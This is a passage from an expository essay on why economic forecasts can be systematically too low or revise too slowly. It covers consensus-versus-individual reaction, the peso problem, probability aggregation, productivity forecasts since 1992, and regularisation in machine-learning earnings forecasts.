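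In the earlier study, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to their consensus. They too found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. They thought this fit the idea that forecasters dislike appearing inconsistent, which would discourage large, rapid changes. If so, forecasters may fully understand the news and still revise their published forecasts gradually.

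The method is weaker in practice because forecasters may revise their forecast of any one event only a few times. In *Evaluating the Rationality of Fixed-Event Forecasts*, Clements proposed pooling revisions across events and showed that this is useful when only a few forecasts are available.

### Why a rational group can look slow

Muth had shown that an average of rational forecasts can respond too little to recent news if some firms hear it later than others. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a way to measure how much information people are missing. They regressed the error of the consensus forecast on its latest revision:

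outcome − consensus = a + b × (consensus − previous consensus).

If b is positive, then when the consensus rises, the outcome tends to be higher than the new consensus, which means the group moved in the right direction but not far enough.

This can happen even when every member of the group is rational. Suppose people are trying to estimate the current rate of inflation, and each person sees a signal equal to the true rate plus some private noise. Each then shrinks the signal toward his or her earlier forecast:

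new forecast = earlier forecast + G × (signal − earlier forecast).

Here G is the best weight to give the signal, like k in the towns example. In a large group, the private noise averages out, so the average signal is the true rate. Averaging everyone's forecasts therefore gives

new consensus = earlier consensus + G × (true rate − earlier consensus).

Call the distance between the true rate and the earlier consensus D. The consensus moves by G × D, which leaves an error of (1 − G) × D. Dividing the error by the revision gives

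b = (1 − G) / G.

Suppose the consensus was 2 per cent, the true rate is 4 per cent, and G is 0.5. The consensus rises to 3 per cent, so the revision and the remaining error are both one point, and b is 1. No forecaster made a mistake. Someone who saw a signal of 4 per cent could not know that the other signals also averaged 4, so they were right to discount their own for its noise. Averaging the forecasts removes the noise, but the consensus still moves only halfway to the true rate because every forecaster discounted their signal.

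The same slope applies to forecasts of future inflation if the effect of each shock fades at a steady rate. The fading shrinks the revision and the predictable part of the error by the same proportion, and later shocks add only unpredictable errors.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.2 for forecasts of American inflation, according to Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), who repeated the test on more data in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. This implies a G of 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 0.45. At that rate, the consensus forecast reflects less than half of the news in the first quarter, and about 9 per cent of the original gap remains after four quarterly updates. Across 13 economic variables, the average b was close to 0.7, which implies a G of about 0.59. Coibion and Gorodnichenko concluded that forecasters had limited information and that the results were unlikely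 to reflect irrationality.

The consensus alone cannot establish this. Suppose everyone sees the same complete information but closes only a share λ of the gap, D, between their old forecast and the right one. The consensus then moves by λ × D, and the predictable part of its error is (1 − λ) × D. The slope is therefore (1 − λ)/λ, the same form as before. A b of 1.2 could come from rational people who each see only part of the information, or from people who see all of it and respond too little.

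### Individuals who overreact

The two explanations make different predictions about individuals. If forecasters are rational, their own revisions should not predict their errors, however noisy their information. Bordalo and colleagues therefore ran the same regression on individual forecasts. They used 22 forecast series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of major financial institutions. Each survey had about 40 participants at a time. Some series started in 1968, and all ended in 2016.

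The table shows five of the series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The average errors are in percentage points.

| Forecast quantity | Average consensus error | Slope of error on revision, consensus | Slope of error on revision, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | −0.06 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Nominal GDP growth | −0.30 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Growth in state and local government consumption | 0.04 | 0.63 | −0.43 |
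| Unemployment rate | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.49 | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The consensus slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5 per cent level in nine. The individual slope was negative in 14 series, and significantly so in eight. A negative slope is a sign of overreaction. For each point by which a forecaster raised a forecast of nominal GDP growth, the outcome minus the new forecast tended to be about 0.22 points lower. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, by contrast, both individual forecasters and the consensus underreacted.

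In these data, slow revision is clearly separate from forecasting too low on average. The consensus inflation forecast responded slowly to news, but its average error was close to zero. The consensus forecast for the ten-year Treasury yield showed no sign of slow revision but was about half a percentage point too high on average. Bordalo and colleagues think it was too high because interest rates fell over most of the period and forecasters only partly adjusted to the trend.

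People who overreact individually can form a group that underreacts. Suppose that each person responds to a surprise with a weight of (1 + θ) × G when the right weight is G. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues propose, θ is positive because people focus too much on outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Their estimates of θ average about 0.5. If G is 0.45, a person whose signal is ten points higher than expected should raise the forecast by 4.5 points, but instead raises it by about 6.8. This is too much for someone with a single noisy signal. But if the whole group's signals average ten points higher than expected, the true value has risen by about ten points, so a consensus that rises by 6.8 has not moved far enough. Individual overreaction and group underreaction can occur together whenever (1 + θ) × G is less than 1.

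If people overreact, the formula (1 − G)/G no longer gives the best weight on a signal, because the consensus slope then depends on both the noise in people's information and their exaggerated response to that information. The 0.45 measures missing information only if individuals are rational, and Bordalo and colleagues reject that assumption for many of their series.

The negative slopes that suggest overreaction could have other causes. A random mistake that makes a recorded forecast too high also makes the revision too high and the error too low, which produces a negative slope. Bordalo and colleagues compared revisions and errors at different forecast horizons, so that the same mistake would not affect both, and still found negative slopes. Forecasters might also exaggerate to stand out from their rivals, but the same pattern appeared in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where individual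 answers are anonymous.

Clements describes a different interpretation by the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer, who argues that people smooth their responses to news. In Fuhrer's analysis, the level of the forecast predicts the error but the revision does not, so the negative slope is not evidence that people overreact. Nordhaus and Durlauf's results are also hard to reconcile with widespread overreaction, since their sample included individual forecasters as well as the consensus, and averaging can explain slow revisions only in the consensus.

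### Slopes that change over time

All these estimates assume that the slope stays the same throughout the period. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), tested this assumption for 24 people who had forecast inflation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1969 and 2014, using more than 50 revisions by each person. They found breaks in the coefficients. These breaks are equally a problem for the theory that people overreact by a constant proportion and the theory that people with noisy information respond rationally to an economy that always works in the same way.

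Later work by Frydman and the economist Morten Tabor shows that the slope depends heavily on the period. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor reports a slope for inflation forecasts of 1.117 in the 1970s, with a standard error of 0.595. For the 160 quarters from 1980 to 2019, the slope was only 0.072, with a standard error of 0.139, which is far below 1.2. Under the formula for rational forecasters, a slope of 0.072 would mean that G is about 0.93, so the consensus took in nearly all the news at once. When Frydman and Tabor used a statistical method to find the dates of the breaks, the slope was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974.

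The noisy-signal model does not easily explain this change. Inflation was much more volatile in the 1970s, which would have justified a higher G if the noise in people's signals had stayed the same. The slope should therefore have been lower in that decade, but it was higher.

Frydman and Tabor argue that rational people cannot foresee every change in how the economy works, even probabilistically, so their errors can show temporary patterns. Suppose inflation rises and forecasters reasonably think it may soon fall back. If it stays high for two years, their forecasts will be too low several times in a row. An economist who later studies those two years will find predictable errors, although no one at the time could have been sure the pattern would last.

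This objection is stronger for inflation than for other quantities. Bordalo and colleagues found consensus slopes of 1.06 and 1.22 for two kinds of private investment, both highly significant. Those series begin in 1981, so the 1970s cannot explain the slopes. For consumer price inflation over the same period, the slope was only 0.29 and not significant, which is consistent with Tabor's account.

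### Averages of probabilities

Averaging can similarly make forecasts of yes-or-no events too moderate, even when each person updates correctly. Suppose that five people each start with a probability of 50 per cent, and that each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Each should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, so the average is also 67 per cent. But someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the odds by 2 five times, which gives 32 to 1, or 97 per cent.

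The psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, gave this as one reason to push an average forecast toward 0 or 100 per cent. Their other reason is that probabilities can't go beyond those limits. A person whose evidence supports 95 per cent can be at most five points too high but much further too low, so random mistakes pull the average of such judgments toward the middle.

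One way to make the adjustment is to use the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, proposed a rule that amounts to averaging the log odds and multiplying by a number greater than 1. In the example, the right multiplier is 5, because the five people have independent evidence. If they had all read the same report, the right multiplier would be 1, leaving the average at 67 per cent. The right multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which an outsider seldom knows.

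Pushing the average toward the nearer end of the scale can also go wrong when the prior is far from 50 per cent. Suppose the five people had started at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. After seeing one piece of evidence each, they would all say 18 per cent, but their combined evidence justifies odds of 32 to 9, or 78 per cent. A rule that moves every probability below 50 per cent toward zero would lower the 18 per cent, when the adjustment should move the average away from the prior, toward 78 per cent.

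### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In these examples, we knew how strong each piece of evidence was. With real forecasts we usually don't, so it is hard to tell whether a particular revision was too large or too small. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test that avoids this problem because it requires only the sequence of probabilities a person gave.

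In one test, economists measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p × (1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and is zero when p is 0 or 100 per cent. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, the average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

The proof for a single revision is short. Let p be the present probability and q the next one. A rational forecaster does not expect to move in either direction, so the expected value of q is p. Then

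expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²,

and

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

The two are equal whatever evidence the forecaster receives. Adding up the revisions gives the same equality for the whole sequence.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 per cent on each of many questions, and half of the events happen. Uncertainty begins at 0.25 and ends at zero, so the movement should average 0.25. If the forecaster always moves toward the correct answer in five steps of ten points, the movement is only 5 × 0.1², or 0.05, which is too little. Anyone who knew this habit could have gone straight to 100 per cent once the forecaster reached 60. By contrast, a forecaster who repeatedly swings between 20 and 80 per cent before learning the answer moves too much. A rational person can receive misleading evidence on any one question, so the comparison needs an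 average over many questions.

Too much movement can also come from a bad starting forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10 per cent to events that happen 60 per cent of the time, then moves to 0 or 100 per cent when the outcome is announced. The starting uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, but the movement averages 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1², or 0.49. The forecaster responded correctly to the announcement, so the excess movement came entirely from the mistaken 10 per cent.

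Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, found a related problem in tests of AI language models. They gave seven models 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold, first with no background information and then with three increasingly detailed briefings. For each model, they measured the update slope, which is how quickly the probability it assigned to the correct answer rose from one level of evidence to the next. This differs from the slope of errors on revisions. The update slope depends partly on the model's initial forecasts, so a high slope doesn't necessarily show that the model uses evidence well.

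Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the update slope across four levels of evidence can be at most 0.4 × (1 − starting probability of the correct answer), provided the probability never falls along the way. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 can have a slope of up to 0.2, while one who starts at 0.9 cannot exceed 0.04, however well they read the evidence. The models' slopes were well below these limits, so the limits did not determine them. Models with worse starting forecasts had steeper slopes on some sets of questions but not others, and with only seven models, some of that variation may be chance. But when Jenkins and Cardei accounted for the accuracy of the starting forecast, the estimated association between early updating and final accuracy became about three times as strong.

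The way researchers prepare the evidence can distort the results even more. In one version of the experiment, the language model that wrote the briefings knew the outcome but was told not to reveal it. The average probability assigned to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but only to 0.57 when the writer did not know the outcome. An audit had found explicit signs of hindsight in fewer than 2 per cent of the first version's briefings, so the difference probably came from which facts the writer chose and emphasised, or from weaker briefings in the second version. Experiments on people carry the same risk if whoever selects the evidence already knows the outcome.

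## When is the current value the right thing to shrink toward?

The current value is the right prior when the expected change is zero. Otherwise, shrinking toward it makes forecasts too low or too high on average, as it did for forecaster B in the towns example.

The shrinkage formula shows how much harm a mistaken prior does. If the signal is right on average and has a weight of k, the prior has the remaining weight of 1 − k, and therefore

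average error = (1 − k) × (average outcome − prior mean).

B's prior was 20 points too low, so B's forecasts were too low by 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. With a poorer survey and a k of 0.2, the same prior would have left them 16 points too low. The choice of prior matters more when the forecaster knows less about the particular case.

### Series with and without a trend

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a shock that averages zero and that nobody can predict:

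next value = current value + shock.

The current value is then the best forecast for next year and every later year. The errors grow at longer horizons because more shocks accumulate, but they still average zero.

Now add a trend of 8 points a year:

next value = current value + 8 + shock.

The best forecast is 8 points above the current value for next year and 40 points above it for five years from now. Someone who forecasts the current value will be too low by those amounts on average. Most of the series that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied had upward trends, which is why cautious growth rates led to such large errors.

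Other quantities tend to return to a normal level. Suppose unemployment is 9 per cent, its normal level is 5 per cent, and half of any gap between the two usually closes within a year. The best forecast for a year from now is 7 per cent, so a forecaster who predicts no change will be too high.

### Averages of past values

Often a forecaster can't tell whether the latest change will last. Milton Friedman had assumed that people estimate their lasting income by averaging their past incomes, giving less weight to earlier years. In *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts* (1960), Muth worked out what kind of series would make such an average the best forecast.

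The current value is the right thing to shrink toward when the series is a random walk plus noise. Each value is then the sum of a permanent part, which moves by shocks that last forever, and a transitory part, which lasts one period. The forecaster sees only the sum, so they should treat the latest value as a noisy signal and move the old forecast a share K of the way toward that value.

To find K, let P be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the permanent part just before a new value arrives, Q the variance of the permanent shocks and R the variance of the transitory ones. The shrinkage formula gives K = P / (P + R). Seeing the new value reduces the uncertainty by K × P, and the next permanent shock adds Q. After a long time the two balance, so Q = K × P. Combining the equations gives

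K² / (1 − K) = Q / R.

If the permanent shocks have half the variance of the transitory ones, K is 0.5, and the forecast gives a weight of 1/2 to the latest value, 1/4 to the one before, 1/8 to the one before that, and so on. As the transitory noise disappears, K approaches 1 and the forecast approaches the current value. When permanent shocks are very rare or small, K is close to zero and the forecast is close to a long-run average. Muth also showed that the best forecast for the next period is the best one for every later period, because only the permanent shocks last.

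Suppose a series has stood at 20 for years and then jumps to 30. With a K of 0.5, the next forecast is 25. If the jump turns out to be permanent and nothing else happens, the following forecasts are 27.5 and 28.75. The three errors are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, all with the same sign, although the forecaster is using the best available rule.

This rule works badly for a series with a steady trend. If the series rises by 8 points every year and K is 0.5, the forecast settles at 16 points below the next value, twice the shortfall from repeating the latest figure. Averaging the past yearly changes instead of the levels fixes this, and it is the best method if the growth rate is a random walk plus noise.

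### When the trend may have changed

A trend can also change suddenly, and forecasters may be unsure whether it has. Suppose a quantity has grown by 8 points a year, and there is now an even chance that its trend has risen to 15. Yearly growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 5. The best first forecast is growth of 11.5 points, halfway between the two trends.

Suppose the trend really has changed and, for simplicity, growth is exactly 15 each year. With normally distributed noise, growth of 15 is exp(7² / (2 × 5²)), or about 2.66, times as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on the faster trend by about 2.66 each year.

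| Year | Probability of the faster trend | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11.5 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 73% | 13.1 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 88% | 14.1 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 | 15 | 0.4 |

The forecasts are too low four times in a row, but by less each time. Nobody with the same information could have corrected them in advance. Before year 2, there was a 73 per cent chance that growth would average 1.9 points more than the forecast and a 27 per cent chance that it would average 5.1 points less. These errors cancel when weighted by their probabilities. An economist who later studies only this series will find a positive average error, but the errors would average zero over many such series, half of which never changed trend.

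Real data would be noisier. Growth above 11.5 raises the probability of the faster trend, and growth below 11.5 lowers it. Even if the trend were 15, first-year growth would be below 11.5 about a quarter of the time, and the forecaster would then revise in the wrong direction.

The speed of learning depends on the size of the change compared with the noise. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves toward the truth each year by

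(difference between the trends)² / (2 × Var(noise)),

which is 49/50 in this example. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would make learning take four times as long.

Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, used this kind of learning to explain why the dollar in the early 1980s was persistently stronger than currency traders' survey forecasts and forward exchange rates had implied. Forward rates are the rates that traders agree on today for a later exchange. Some economists concluded that the market was irrational.

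Lewis pointed to an unexpected rise in Americans' demand for money around the autumn of 1981. The Federal Reserve did not increase the money supply enough to match it, so the rise should have strengthened the dollar. In Lewis's model, traders are at first unsure whether the change will last, so they attribute too much of it to temporary noise and underestimate future growth in money demand. Under cautious assumptions, the model reproduced about half of the underprediction implied by forward rates, which makes learning a serious explanation for these errors but leaves a large part of them unexplained.

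### The peso problem

Economists call this difficulty the "peso problem". Before 1976, Mexico had fixed the peso to the dollar for more than twenty years, yet bank deposits in Mexico paid much more interest than similar US deposits. Savers seemed to be demanding compensation for a fall in the peso that had not happened. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it lost 46 per cent of its value. Most accounts credit Friedman with the name. Lewis (1995), in *Puzzles in International Financial Markets*, credits Kenneth Rogoff with first writing about the problem, in a 1980 study of peso futures.

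Suppose each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a devaluation that cuts the peso's value by 40 per cent. A rational trader forecasts a fall of 4 per cent a year, the average of the possible outcomes. In every year without a devaluation, the peso ends up 4 points higher than the forecast, and in a year with one it ends up 36 points lower. These errors average zero in the long run. But there is a 12 per cent chance of twenty years in a row without a devaluation, and an economist who studied only those years would find twenty errors of the same size and sign.

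Lewis distinguishes between learning about a shift that may already have happened and expecting one that may still come. Strictly, the term "peso problem" refers only to the second, though economists also use it loosely for both. A forecaster's errors fade while learning about a past shift, whereas a forecaster who expects a future shift keeps erring in the same direction until it happens, and then makes one large error in the opposite direction.

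A forecaster who allows for a future shift can underpredict a boom for as long as it lasts. If growth is 15 points a year and there is a 20 per cent chance each year that it will drop back to 8, the best forecast is 13.6. That is 1.4 points too low in every year of the boom and 5.6 points too high in the year it ends. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) makes the same point about share and currency prices, which reflect unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones and so can make a market look flawed when it isn't.

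### US inflation in the 1970s

American inflation forecasts are a demanding test of the idea. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Zarnowitz, 1992) examined what is now the Survey of Professional Forecasters, then a quarterly survey by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The data cover 42 surveys from the end of 1968 to the start of 1979 and 79 people who answered at least twelve of them. The table gives the average errors in percentage points of quarterly change.

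| Quarter forecast | Average error, inflation | Forecasters too low on inflation | Average error, real growth | Forecasters too high on real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.16 | 89% | −0.04 | 66% |
| 1 ahead | 0.30 | 96% | −0.23 | 89% |
| 2 ahead | 0.39 | 98% | −0.26 | 86% |
| 3 ahead | 0.49 | 99% | −0.35 | 90% |
| 4 ahead | 0.61 | 99% | −0.53 | 98% |

Prices rose by only about 1.6 per cent a quarter on average, so an error of 0.61 is large. The forecasters' near-unanimity adds little evidence, since they all faced the same shocks. They also overpredicted real growth, so a general reluctance to predict large numbers can't explain their errors. Inflation and output both turned out worse than almost everyone had expected.

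On average, the forecasters expected inflation to fall rather than stay at its current rate, as they would if they regarded the price rises as temporary. Zarnowitz's regressions imply that the consensus forecast averaged about 1.4 per cent for the current quarter but only 1.2 per cent for three quarters later. Actual inflation three quarters later averaged 1.6 per cent. The current value would therefore have been a better prior in this case than the one they used, because carrying forward their own estimate for the current quarter would have cut the average shortfall roughly in half.

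The average error was positive over more than ten years, and Zarnowitz reports that forecasters underestimated inflation most of the time in the 1970s. Individual misses persisted for about three quarters. The consensus error for the current quarter had correlations of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.23 with the errors one, two and three quarters earlier. By six quarters the correlation was −0.34, so a miss tended to be followed eventually by one in the other direction.

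Some of this looks like learning. Zarnowitz cites a study by the economists R. W. Hafer and Scott Hein, who found that the survey's average inflation forecasts were more accurate in 1975–79 than in 1970–74. Frydman and Tabor found that the consensus forecast adjusted too slowly only between 1972 and 1974, which also suggests that the difficulty was temporary.

But forecasters also seem to have neglected information about their own mistakes. Official figures for prices and output are revised many times, so forecasters at the time may not have been able to see an error calculated from today's data. Zarnowitz therefore reconstructed the figures available at each survey and tested whether the errors that forecasters could have known about were correlated over time. For 20 people's inflation forecasts at four horizons, he found correlations significant at the 10 per cent level in about two thirds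 of the 80 series. For real growth the share was 27 per cent. Zarnowitz acknowledges that keeping track of so many revisions would have been laborious, but forecasters didn't need exact figures to notice that inflation was repeatedly higher than they had predicted.

Zarnowitz did not accept that the early 1970s were too hard to forecast for the forecasters to be blamed. When inflation is volatile, people have more reason to study the data carefully. The same forecasters also predicted other quantities much better in the same years. The joint test of intercept and slope rejected 44 per cent of the inflation series at the 5 per cent level, but fewer than 10 per cent of the others. This contrast is only suggestive, because rational learning produces correlated errors, which can make the test reject too often. Learning is a reasonable explanation for a year or two of underprediction around 1973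 and 1974, but a much less convincing one for the whole decade, because forecasters received a new inflation figure every quarter.

### Productivity growth since 1992

Forecasters of productivity growth have much less opportunity to learn. Every year, participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters predict the average growth of labour productivity, or output per hour worked, over the next ten years. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* by N. Kundan Kishor compares the median predictions with actual growth.

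| Period of forecast | Median ten-year forecast | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | about 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | not yet known |

From 1992 to 1998 the forecast stayed at 1.5 per cent and was too low every year, by between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Over a decade, growth of 1.5 per cent raises output per hour by 16 per cent, while growth of 2.7 per cent, which corresponds to the largest error, raises it by 31 per cent. These seven errors are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because the ten-year periods overlap heavily and all include the years from 1998 to 2002. Forecasters also couldn't learn from the errors at the time, since the first ten-year outcome was not available until 2002.

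Forecasters could watch yearly growth, but the first published figures were much too low. In February 1997, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by only 0.7 per cent a year over the previous ten years. Its first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 per cent, which statisticians later raised to 2.7 per cent after getting new data on hours worked and reclassifying software as investment. The forecast of 1.5 per cent was therefore about double the rate published at the time. The Congressional Budget Office had the same difficulty. It raised its ten-year projection from 1.15 per cent in 1997 to 2.7 per cent in 2001, as revised data became available.

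The lag in the 1990s fits plausible learning well, because forecasters could not respond to growth that the statistics did not yet show. Even accurate statistics would have left them uncertain for years. Suppose a forecaster thinks trends of 1.5 and 2.5 per cent are equally likely, and yearly growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The log odds in favour of the true trend then rise by an average of only 0.22 a year, by the formula above, so the forecaster would need about 13 years to become 95 per cent sure of it.

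When the boom ended, forecasters overpredicted instead. They had raised the forecast to 2.5 per cent by 2004, and growth then fell to about 1.3 per cent. Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss turning points in both directions. An average of past growth rates, such as the one Muth's rule gives, makes much the same errors. The record is therefore not evidence of a permanent preference for low numbers, although two turning points are too few to rule one out.

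Nobody knows yet whether the latest forecasts are too low, because the ten years they cover have not finished. In February 2023, in the first survey after the launch of ChatGPT, forecasters lowered their median ten-year forecast to 1.3 per cent. They did not begin to raise it until a year later, and by early 2026 it had reached 1.8 per cent. Kishor sees a parallel with the 1990s, when heavy investment in technology preceded any clear improvement in the official statistics. But enthusiasm about a technology is weak evidence that 1.3 per cent was too low, since some of the bolder projections of the 1990s did not come true.

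### How stubborn can a prior be?

Critics of these explanations object that people can excuse any run of errors by choosing a suitable prior. In the earlier example, where the trend rises from 8 to 15, a forecaster who starts with only a 1 in 20 chance that it has changed first forecasts 8.35. If growth is 15 every year, the first four errors are about 6.7, 6.1, 5.1 and 3.5, so this forecaster takes three years to reach 11.5, the earlier forecaster's first forecast. Someone who starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes seven years and someone who starts with 1 in a million takes fourteen, though all three apply Bayes' theorem correctly.

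Fading errors therefore show that a forecaster was reasonable only if the prior was also reasonable before the errors began. The natural way to check the prior is to count how often similar trends have changed in the past. Suppose 40 comparable series, each covering ten years, contain 20 changes of trend. Over 400 years of data, that is a 5 per cent chance of a change in any one year. If half of the changes were accelerations, the chance of an acceleration was 2.5 per cent a year. A forecaster who began with 0.1 per cent a year would have to explain why this series was so much more stable than the others. Anyone who uses slow learning to defend low forecasts of AI progress after 2024 needs a similar count.

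Such counts are rough because the analyst has to decide which series are comparable and how large a change must be to qualify, and can easily make these choices with the outcome in mind. The history may also be unrepresentative. As Lewis notes, a sample can contain too many shifts as well as too few, though economists have mostly studied samples with too few. Productivity growth has had two large turning points since the early 1990s. Two are enough to discredit a forecaster who treated such changes as nearly impossible, but too few to estimate whether to expect one every ten years or every thirty.

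Even large amounts of data may not distinguish a rational fear of change from a mistake. *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading* (Evans and Lewis, 1992) studied returns on foreign currencies, which economists had found easier to predict than they should be if traders were rational and unconcerned about risk. One possible cause was that some traders had "regressive expectations", meaning they expected prices to move back toward an earlier level. Evans and Lewis could reject a simple version of this theory, in which these traders' influence on the market was constant. They could not tell whether that influence varied over time, whether the market had a peso problem (a rational fear of a large change that rarely occurs in the data), or both.

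## What other reasons could a competent forecaster have for predicting low?

Even with a sensible prior, a forecaster may not publish the mean of the outcome. They may have too little data to know how strongly to respond to new evidence, or they may lose more from a forecast that is too high than from one that is too low. Some forecasters report a median, and others choose forecasts that could help their reputation or win them a prize. Any of these could make a competent forecaster fail the standard tests, but only unequal losses and reporting a median directly explain forecasts that are too low on average.

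### Penalties in statistical forecasting

In the towns example, the forecaster knew how noisy the survey was and could work out the right weight. In practice, forecasters have to estimate such weights from past data, often for dozens of variables at once, and the estimates partly reflect accidents of the sample. Statisticians therefore use regularisation, which means deliberately limiting how closely a model fits past data. One method, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large coefficients. With a single coefficient b, it minimises

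average squared error + λ × b².

A larger λ pulls b closer to zero.

*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025) argues that regularisation can explain why forecasts fail the test that regresses errors on revisions. It compares machine-learning forecasts of American companies' yearly earnings per share between 1986 and 2019 with the median forecasts of professional analysts. Besides ridge regression, it uses gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, and random forests, which average many trees.

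| Forecaster | Slope of error on revision, one year | Mean squared error, one year | Slope of error on revision, two years | Mean squared error, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.114 | 0.959 | −0.003 | 1.988 |
| Ridge regression | 0.006 | 0.918 | −0.606 | 4.011 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | 0.901 | −0.233 | 2.088 |
| Random forest | 0.044 | 0.892 | −0.237 | 2.076 |

At one year, the analysts underreacted and the algorithms came closer to the ideal slope of zero. At two years, the algorithms overreacted strongly. Software has no emotions, so Frank and colleagues conclude that failing the test doesn't prove psychological bias. But the comparison is imperfect, because the algorithms used the analysts' consensus forecast as an input and may have reproduced some of its errors.

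### Two forces in one formula

In the model that Frank and colleagues propose, a company's earnings depend on its underlying condition, and a share ρ of any departure from normal carries over to the next year. The forecaster sees a signal equal to this condition plus noise. If the noise is unrelated from year to year, their formula becomes

slope of error on revision = [(1 − ρ²) × λ − ρ² × N] / [(1 − ρ²) × S + (1 + ρ²) × N],

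where S is the variance of the underlying condition and N is the variance of the noise.

The two terms in the numerator have opposite effects on the slope. The penalty makes the forecaster respond too little to real changes in the company's condition, which raises the slope. The forecaster also responds to noise that will be gone next year, which lowers the slope.

This doesn't yet show that a rational forecaster would fail the test. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and S and N are both 1. Without a penalty, the forecaster multiplies the latest signal by 0.45. By definition, this coefficient gives the smallest mean squared error, so any penalty makes the forecasts worse if the forecaster knows ρ, S and N.

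Even without a penalty, the slope is about −0.41, because the forecaster uses only the latest signal. If last year's signal was high and this year's is low, the company is probably in better condition than this year's signal suggests. A forecaster who ignores last year's signal will cut the forecast too far. Frank and colleagues describe the unpenalised weight as the standard Kalman filter formula. But a Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy signals, and it uses earlier signals as well as the latest one. The weighted average that Muth studied also does this.

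| Forecast | Slope of error on revision | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest signal, no penalty | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| Latest signal, with a penalty chosen to pass the test | 0 | 0.78 |
| All signals, no penalty | 0 | 0.44 |

Using all the signals removes the predictable errors and gives the most accurate forecasts. In this version of the model, the test correctly detects that the forecaster has wasted information.

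### When the penalty pays

A penalty helps when the forecaster has to estimate the coefficient. Suppose the right coefficient is B, and the estimate equals B plus a sampling error with an average of zero and a variance of V. If the forecaster multiplies the estimate by m, the extra squared error is proportional to

(1 − m)² × B² + m² × V,

which is smallest when

m = B² / (B² + V).

If B is 0.5 and V is 0.0625, the best m is 0.8. The formula for m is the same shrinkage formula, applied to a coefficient instead of a forecast. With more data, V falls toward zero and m rises toward 1.

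A penalty of the right size also makes forecasts more efficient on average. Over many such estimates, regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 0.8 for the unshrunk forecasts, which means they are exaggerated, and 1 for the shrunk forecasts. However, a forecaster who relies on one estimate for years will keep repeating its sampling error. An economist who later has the whole record can find a pattern that the forecaster had too little data to see. Limited data is therefore a sound defence of some failed tests, but it doesn't predict that errors will always lean toward caution.

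### How well does regularisation fit the earnings data?

The best evidence comes from varying the strength of regularisation in gradient boosting. The learning rate determines how much of each new correction the method keeps, so a lower rate means stronger regularisation. As Frank and colleagues raised the rate from 0.01 to 0.4, the slope of errors on revisions fell from 0.675 to −0.040. The one-year forecasts were most accurate at a rate of 0.1, where the slope was 0.058. At a rate of 0.3, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the mean squared error was 0.923, compared with 0.901 at a rate of 0.1.

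Someone who chose the setting for accuracy would therefore fail the test. But with almost 100,000 observations, the test can detect tiny departures from efficiency. Judging by the spread of the revisions, correcting the forecasts for a slope of 0.058 would reduce their mean squared error by only about 0.3 per cent.

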